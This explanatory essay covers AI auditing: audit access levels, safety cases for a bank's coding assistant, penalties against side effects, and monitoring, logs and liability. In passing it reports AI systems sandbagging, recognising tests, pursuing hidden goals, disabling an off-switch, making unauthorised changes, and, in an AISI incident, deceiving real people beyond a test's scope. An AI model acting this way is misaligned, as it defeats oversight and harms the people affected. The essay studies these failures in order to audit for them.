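| Level | Duration | Auditor's access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some company documents | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
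| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, training data, records of computing use | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

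Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced companies, but consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage runs an institute that promotes auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that would carry out audits, so they have an interest in auditing's success.

The Illinois audit resembles the half of a level 2 audit that examines an organisation's documents and decisions. In the other, technical half, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first failure to hire an auditor, about the estimated minimum cost of a level 2 audit. A developer that cared only about money might therefore pay the fine once, although a second violation can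 cost $3 million.

Finding independent auditors will also be hard. A common rule of thumb in other fields is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, but National Law Review expects the Illinois law to cover only a handful of companies. Auditors may also depend on those companies for resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack in which an OpenAI model had taken part, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR used a model from the same family for the investigation. A public fund could pay for such work, and at level 3 Brundage and colleagues would require funding from someone other than the audited company.

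The levels mainly measure how well an audit resists deception by the company. In a Lawfare conversation, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Higher levels make that kind of cheating harder, but they help less if the developer is honest and the model itself recognises the test. At level 4, secure logs can prove which model a company is running, but not what the model has learned to pursue. Brundage and colleagues say that uncertainties remain even at level 3, including unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques, the methods for making a model behave as intended. They do want auditors to examine the danger that a model pursues the wrong goal, and harms such as addiction to AI, so their audits would cover much more than the Illinois one.

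### A safety case for one claim

The Code requires a justification for releasing a model but doesn't prescribe its form. In some dangerous industries the usual form is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim goes at the top, supporting claims underneath, and the evidence for each at the bottom. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors would check developers' safety cases from level 2 upwards.

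Suppose a bank wants to use a model as a coding assistant. The model would propose changes to the bank's software, and programmers would review them. The developer's safety case might include this tree.

Claim: this model will not pursue a harmful hidden goal in this deployment.

1. Training gave the model no such goal.
   - A record of every training signal and how much it counted
   - A search of the training data for anything that rewarded deception or cheating
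2. Investigators would have found such a goal if it existed, and they found none.
   - The investigators' report
   - The share of deliberately planted goals that the same investigators found in other models
3. The model behaves as well in real use as it does in tests.
   - Test results and samples of its work for earlier customers
   - A comparison of its behaviour when it recognises a test and when it doesn't
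4. If the model tried anyway, the bank would stop it before it did harm.
   - Trials in which testers told a copy of the model to slip harmful code past the bank's reviewers
   - A list of the systems the model can reach, and proof that the bank runs the version the investigators tested

Training records are useful but inconclusive, because they don't show what a model learned from its training signals. Auditing games give some support to claims about investigators' ability to find hidden behaviours, because they measure how often investigators succeed. But the best tool in AuditBench found only 58% of planted behaviours, and real ones are probably harder to find.

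The claim about real use has the least support from current evidence, and some evidence counts against it. In a small experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut about five times as often when its instructions didn't mention that the task measured behaviour. Weak evidence for this claim also undermines the investigators' findings, because a model that recognises an investigation may behave well throughout it.

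The bank's safeguards are the easiest to test. Those tests can show that a harmful goal would not succeed, but not that the model will not pursue one. A regulator should make the developer reword its top-level claim to match the evidence.

In a rough calculation with made-up numbers, improving the safeguards helps more than improving the search for hidden goals. If one model in five has a harmful hidden goal, a clean result from an audit that finds 58% of such goals still leaves about a 10% chance of one. If the bank would stop 95% of first attempts and then shut the model down, the probability of harm falls to about 0.5%. With the same safeguards and a weaker audit that finds only 22%, the probability would be about 0.8%. But if the safeguards stopped 99% of first attempts, even the weaker audit would leave only about 0.2%. The 95% and 99% would come from trials, however, in which a model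 with a hidden goal might deliberately perform badly.

### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

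A regulator can keep safety cases and still adopt Leveson's approach by having a separate team try to refute each branch of the argument. In the bank's case, that team would try to train a model with a hidden goal that passed all the same tests. If it succeeded, the developer would have to find new evidence. The team would need the same access as the people who wrote the safety case, and pay that didn't depend on the verdict. The Code's requirement to describe when the justification would fail is a small step in this direction.

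Another objection is that engineers understand how gas leaks ignite, but nobody has a comparable theory of how models acquire goals, so a neat tree of claims could make guesswork look like engineering. Supporters can reply that the tree exposes guesswork that a long list of good test scores can hide. If the developer can't support the claim about real use, the regulator can see that and limit the model to uses in which safeguards would be enough, such as proposing code but not installing it. This reply works only if the regulator is willing to reject an incomplete case, and it will get weaker as models become better at evading safeguards.

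Safety cases also go out of date. If the bank later connects the assistant to its payment system, the list of systems the model can reach is wrong, and the trials no longer cover the danger. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse or drop to a lower level when an important assumption changes. That would work for a new connection, which the bank can log, but it is harder when the model's behaviour shifts gradually, because nobody has agreed how large a change should count.

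Finally, a safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought to include. The bank's case could be sound in every branch and still omit the possibility that the bank's programmers, after two years of approving the assistant's code, can no longer spot mistakes in it.

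## How can anyone audit for side effects that nobody has named?

If the bank's programmers slowly lost the ability to spot mistakes in the assistant's code, the assistant could still pass every test in the safety case, because none of them measures the programmers' skill. Each test compares a measurement, such as a sabotage rate or loneliness score, with a limit or baseline, but no one has chosen what to measure for a side effect that hasn't been named.

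Few AI safety tests look for risks that nobody has named. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Of these, 170 check for known risks in predetermined ways, such as sending a model a fixed list of prompts, and another 33 look for new examples of a known kind of risk. Only two could reveal a risk that nobody had anticipated. Chatbots that adapt to each user make such risks harder to find. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits rely on the assumption that someone can describe a harm without watching real use, and so may miss harm that emerges over a long series of conversations.

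### What happens to whatever the training signal omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect unnamed side effects to be bad more often than good. In its model, people value L features of the world, but the training signal depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The system changes the world step by step to increase the signal, but limited resources prevent it from raising every feature forever. If this process converges, every omitted feature will have fallen to its lowest possible value, because until then the system can always give up a little of that feature to gain a little more of one the signal includes.

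Their example is a feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The company measures only revenue and engagement quality, so its training signal is the sum of those two. Suppose the feed starts in chronological order with the made-up values in the top row, and the system then raises the two measured features equally while the other two fall equally.

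| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Training signal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system helps people because it moves attention from plentiful features to scarce ones. After the signal reaches 10, each further gain does more harm than good. The final step raises the signal by 0.14 but lowers diversity and well-being by a combined 2. The company's dashboard would show improvement throughout, even though the feed ends up worse than it began. An early experiment would also have correctly found that the new ranking helped.

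In this example the loss is limited because the omitted features can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in other cases a system that keeps optimising will reach an outcome at least as bad as any someone names, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for instance, when each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses, as it is here.

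Companies change the signals they optimise, as Facebook did when it changed its weights several times. The theorem therefore shows the direction in which an incomplete signal pushes a feed, but can't predict how far a particular feed has moved in that direction. A signal can also mislead without omitting anything important. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a simple model that even a small reward for a means can keep a system pursuing the means without ever reaching the end.

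One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is for a person to keep updating the signal so that it counts the features where a small gain is currently worth most for the resources it uses. In the example, that worth is 1 divided by twice the feature's value. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the other two features, so the company's signal is right at first. Once all four features reach 5, a small gain is worth the same for each, and the person should stop. But this person has to see all four values, so somebody must already have named the missing features. The other remedy is a system that leaves every omitted feature unchanged, and researchers have tried to build one without listing the features.

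### A penalty on change in general

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Its designers could subtract points for the vase, but they can't list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment as a whole. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote such a penalty as

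total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets how much that counts. The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal, because each one gave simulated robots a reason to do something perverse.

| Baseline | Perverse result |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | In a sushi restaurant, the robot takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
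| The world if the robot had never acted | The robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot opens the front door, letting in wind that will break a vase, and has no reason to close it again |

The choice of the measure d also matters. If every irreversible change carries the same penalty, a robot is penalized no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues used relative reachability, which counts how many situations the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Pushing a crate into a corner rules out every situation in which the crate stands elsewhere, so it carries a larger penalty than pushing the crate along a wall.

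Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced situations with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

reward = task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

Here Qᵢ is how well the robot could achieve extra goal i after acting or after doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are three extra goals and the robot could score 10 on each if it did nothing. If it walks through the vase, the scores become 4, 9 and 10, a total change of 7. If it walks round the vase, they become 10, 9 and 10, a change of 1. The short route earns a task reward of 1 and the long one 0.9. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' usual setting, the short route scores 1 − 0.67 × 7/30 ≈ 0.84 and the long one 0.9 − 0.67 × 1/30 ≈ 0.88,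 so the robot walks round the vase.

Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, with no need to mention vases, and in one of their small grid worlds five were enough to prevent the damage. That was encouraging for preventing unnamed harms, since breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once. However, one version of the robot still disabled its own off-switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to much larger simulated worlds, using only one extra goal.

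### Why the penalty doesn't transfer to feeds and chatbots

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains several of the obstacles. One is that doing nothing isn't always safe, and would be disastrous for software driving a car on a motorway. A feed has to show something, and a chatbot that stays silent when a user mentions suicide can do harm.

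Many environments are also so sensitive that any action changes the future. Each video a feed recommends alters what the viewer does next and perhaps whom they talk to. A heavy penalty on such changes would stop the system from acting, and a light one would allow nearly everything. Some changes are also welcome. If a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor about a lump, it may change that person's life more than flattery would. Lindner and colleagues conclude that someone still has to specify which effects are good and which are bad, the task the penalty was meant to avoid.

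The most serious obstacle to auditing for unnamed side effects is describing the world in enough detail. A program can list every position in a grid and compute which ones a robot can still reach, but nobody has such a list for a society. If the description omits how politicians write or how well programmers read code, a penalty for side effects can't count a change in either.

### Listing what an agent may change

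The problem returned with language models that act through software, but it is easier to handle there because a computer can log every email sent and every file changed. Researchers can list what an agent may do and count everything else it does, without having to list what it must not do.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of permitted changes. Eleven models attempted every task. The agent made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In a typical failure, an agent that was asked to reply to a customer also commented on a linked internal ticket. Agents did worst on ambiguous requests. For example, when they were asked to forward Alice's email and there were two with the same subject, they often picked one without asking. On the unambiguous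 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The method detects changes that its designers never imagined, but it doesn't measure whether they did any harm, and someone has to write a list for every task.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents. It compares several overseers' scores for a proposed action with their scores for a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) instead aims to make changes reversible, using a file system that holds an agent's changes for review. Without this system, no agent reliably prevented the damage in 11 tasks where a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. Makers of software tools can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory (*Small agents should know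 what their tools do*, 2026).

These methods protect only what a computer records, so they miss harms such as a customer losing trust in a company after a strange email.

### The cost of measuring everything

An auditor could measure as many outcomes as possible, say 200, including sleep, spending, friendships and school marks. If the product affects none of them and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, about 10 will still appear to change by chance.

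Now suppose that five of the 200 really do change, each by 0.02 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (a + b)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a is 1.96 for a 5% test, and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This gives about 39,000 people per group, the same as for the trial of chatbot dependence. On average the auditor would then find four of the five real effects along with about ten false ones, so only about 29% of the alarms would be genuine.

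The simplest correction divides the 5% among the 200 tests, so each runs at 0.025%. That raises a to 3.66 and n to about 101,000. Alternatively, the auditor could repeat the original experiment on new people and keep only the effects that appear both times. The two rounds together need about 78,000 people per group and cut false alarms from ten per audit to about one in every two audits. However, each real effect has only a 64% chance of passing both rounds.

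A platform with 45 million users could fill two groups of 101,000 with under half a percent of them. An academic trial with 490 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, or 0.29 after the correction. Money and access therefore limit outsiders far more than they limit platforms. But even a platform testing 200 outcomes would measure only those that someone had thought to include. If housing officials began to discount letters that sounded like a chatbot, questions about sleep or spending would not reveal it. Other methods either preserve the ability to test for a harm that someone names later or make it more likely that someone will notice one.

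### Keeping some people off the feature

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people who don't receive a new feature while everyone else does. Companies often end such comparisons after a few weeks, but Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran one experiment for 21 months. It assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different amounts of advertising and found that the effect on listening was about three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

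Pandora knew what it wanted to measure, but a randomized holdout group can also help find harms that nobody has thought of. If a doctor suggests two years after launch that a feature worsens eating disorders, researchers can then compare people who got the feature with the holdout group, which would otherwise not exist as a fair comparison. They don't need measurements from the start, because random assignment made the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

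The holdout group should consist of people who have never used the feature, because the experiment on X's two feeds suggests that switching a ranking off may not undo its effects. Over two years, the groups with and without the feature may also lose different kinds of users. Comparing these groups would not show effects that reach everyone, such as politicians' angrier posts. To measure those, a company would have to withhold the feature from a whole region and compare that region with similar ones, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

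### Releasing a product in stages

A company can also limit how many people an unexpected behavior affects by first releasing a system to a limited number of users. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to some users. It had built the chatbot for search, but some people held long personal conversations with it, in which it sometimes became hostile. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and ten days after the launch it capped each conversation at five questions.

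Users could see that something was wrong with Microsoft's chatbot and publicise it, and the company could change the product at once, even if nobody there had listed declarations of love as a risk. But a release stage with few users will probably miss rare harms, and one that lasts two weeks can reveal a chatbot's outbursts but not a dependence that takes months to develop.

### Reading what the system did

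Logs record much that a test score omits. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that only the logs show how an agent got its result. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. Agents in a project called AI Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In the researchers' own test, an agent made up a phone number, and nobody noticed until a later review.

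To review sessions without a predefined list of faults, a person or a model first describes in free text what went wrong in each one. A program then groups similar descriptions, and people examine and name the groups. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) automated most of this process in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* and identified 538 kinds of failure in about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents.

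Their paper also addresses when an auditor can stop reading. The classic estimate, which statisticians call Good–Turing, is

chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (sessions read)

If an auditor has read 1,000 sessions and 20 kinds of failure have each appeared only once, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 2%. Kinds seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. The estimate becomes unreliable if the auditor recalculates it after every session and stops as soon as it looks good. Li and colleagues devised an upper limit on this chance that stays valid, with 95% confidence, however often the auditor checks. With this limit, it took an average of 3,045 of the coding sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

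For a service with a million sessions a day, 10% could still mean 100,000 daily failures of kinds the auditor never saw, and the figure doesn't measure how serious they are. It holds only if the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and someone can recognise a failure. A conversation in which a chatbot flatters a lonely user may look like a success, and the log doesn't record any effects after the user closes the app.

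Privacy limits what auditors may read, and technical limits can leave gaps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models to forecast misbehaviour, but it excludes those with file attachments, so it would miss any fault that occurs only in them. Once auditors have named a fault, automated classifiers can count it with little effort. *Wink* (2026) describes classifiers that check 10% of a coding agent's daily traffic, about 8,000 sessions, for known kinds of misbehaviour.

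### An incident that the test was not designed to find

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge and scored each run by whether the agent solved it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, sometimes by trying to deceive them. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, and found no resulting real-world harm. The agents were trying to complete their task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

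General monitoring of the institute's systems, rather than the test's own results, brought this to light when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the testing systems. Staff then read that run, found the misconduct and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring for anything unusual had caught conduct that nobody had listed, but only three days after it began, and it might have missed an agent whose traffic looked normal.

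The logs were just as important, because once staff knew what to look for, they could search all 122 runs. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. If someone had read only five runs at random, the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice, there would have been a 65% chance that none of them showed the behaviour.

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider this as models became more capable. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope while the test runs. This monitoring requires defining the scope, but not listing every way an agent could go outside it.

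### Reports from people who notice harm

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia noticed an unusual number of babies born with severely shortened limbs and linked the defects to the drug. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors, and now patients, can report suspected side effects, including ones that no trial measured.

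Such reports don't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Drug regulators partly get round this by comparing products with one another:

reporting ratio = (share of this product's reports that mention the problem) / (share of all other products' reports that mention it)

Suppose a regulator collected reports about chatbots, and 30 of the 600 reports about one companion chatbot mentioned lost sleep, compared with 100 of the 10,000 about all the others. The rates would be 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5. One common rule for medicines is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports mention the effect, and chance is an unlikely explanation. News coverage can inflate the ratio, so a high ratio is a reason to start a proper study, not proof of harm.

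The thalidomide cases stood out because such injuries are otherwise very rare. If a feed makes millions of people slightly more irritable, no doctor will see anything unusual and few users will blame the feed. Reporting therefore works best for severe, distinctive harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide.

No reporting system for AI has the reach of the Yellow Card scheme, though volunteers run a public AI Incident Database. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks on their proposed audit list with the database's 300 most recent entries. The list covered every incident except those that did little harm and those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents. This comparison is a useful check on any list of risks, but the database contains only harms that someone has already recognised and attributed to AI. Developers' plans for finding novel risks also vary.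 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% on monitoring for such risks because its framework has no process for identifying them after release.

### Whistleblowers and court disclosure

Sometimes a company already knows about a side effect that people outside it haven't named. Facebook's staff heard in 2019 that Polish political parties were posting angrier content, but the public learned this only through Frances Haugen's leak in 2021. Meta's Project Myst survey became widely known through the trial in Los Angeles.

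Court disclosure is well suited to uncovering unexpected findings because lawyers can demand whole categories of documents, such as all internal research on teenagers, without knowing that a particular study exists. A regulator that asks a company precise questions may get answers to them without ever learning of the study. But an early settlement may keep the documents confidential, and leaks and lawsuits cannot reveal side effects that nobody inside the company noticed.

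### Outsiders who try things

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews often seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter had checked the software for bias before releasing it, but now ran a larger study. In that study, the software favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points and women over men by 8. Twitter stopped using the software for most photographs in 2021.

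That summer Twitter published the code and offered prizes for finding further harms. The winner showed that the software preferred faces that were slim, young and light-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out elderly and disabled people, and that it favoured text in Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's own study had named none of these harms. The entrants brought concerns that its staff had not thought to test, and they could run the software as often as they liked.

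Cropping was easy to examine because anyone could see the result straight away. Effects on people's lives take longer to appear, and researchers need data to study them. Vetted researchers who request data under the DSA must explain why they need it for a particular project. This protects users' privacy, but it favours researchers who already have a hypothesis over those who want to explore the data without one.

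### How the law treats the unforeseen

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess any "actual or foreseeable" negative effects for most of the systemic risks it lists. Because this includes actual effects, a company can't exclude one that is already occurring on the ground that nobody could have predicted it. But Article 34 requires only a diligent search, so a company that searched carefully and missed the effect has probably complied. An auditor can judge diligence without knowing what the company missed, by checking whether it kept holdout groups, read complaints that fitted no category, and followed up its own researchers' odd findings.

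Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a company can't plead ignorance of a defect that a competent researcher could have found. It also covers knowledge that emerges after release, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance through updates. If scientists discover a danger while a chatbot's maker is still updating the model, the maker therefore can't rely on what was known at launch.

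English judges have read the same defence in the earlier directive narrowly. In 2001 the High Court ruled in favour of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers had known that some blood was infected but could not tell which bags. The judge held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if the producer can't detect it in a particular item. If courts applied this reasoning to chatbots, a maker that knew its model occasionally encouraged self-harm could not defend itself by saying that it couldn't predict which conversations would be affected.

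Supporters of the defence fear that without it, companies would withhold useful products or be unable to insure them. Critics reply that it leaves the first victims to bear the losses from an experiment that the company profits from. The directive lets member states deny the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest, so a government could deny it for companion chatbots aimed at children.

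A company with millions of users may struggle to prove the defence that science could not have discovered a harm. Random assignment is an old and well-understood method, so the company can hardly make that claim if a six-month trial would have revealed that its chatbot made isolated people ill. The defence would be more plausible for an effect that appears only when thousands of people use the same product, such as officials discounting letters that sound like a chatbot. But a tenant whose letter an official ignored would have no claim in the first place, because the directive compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data.
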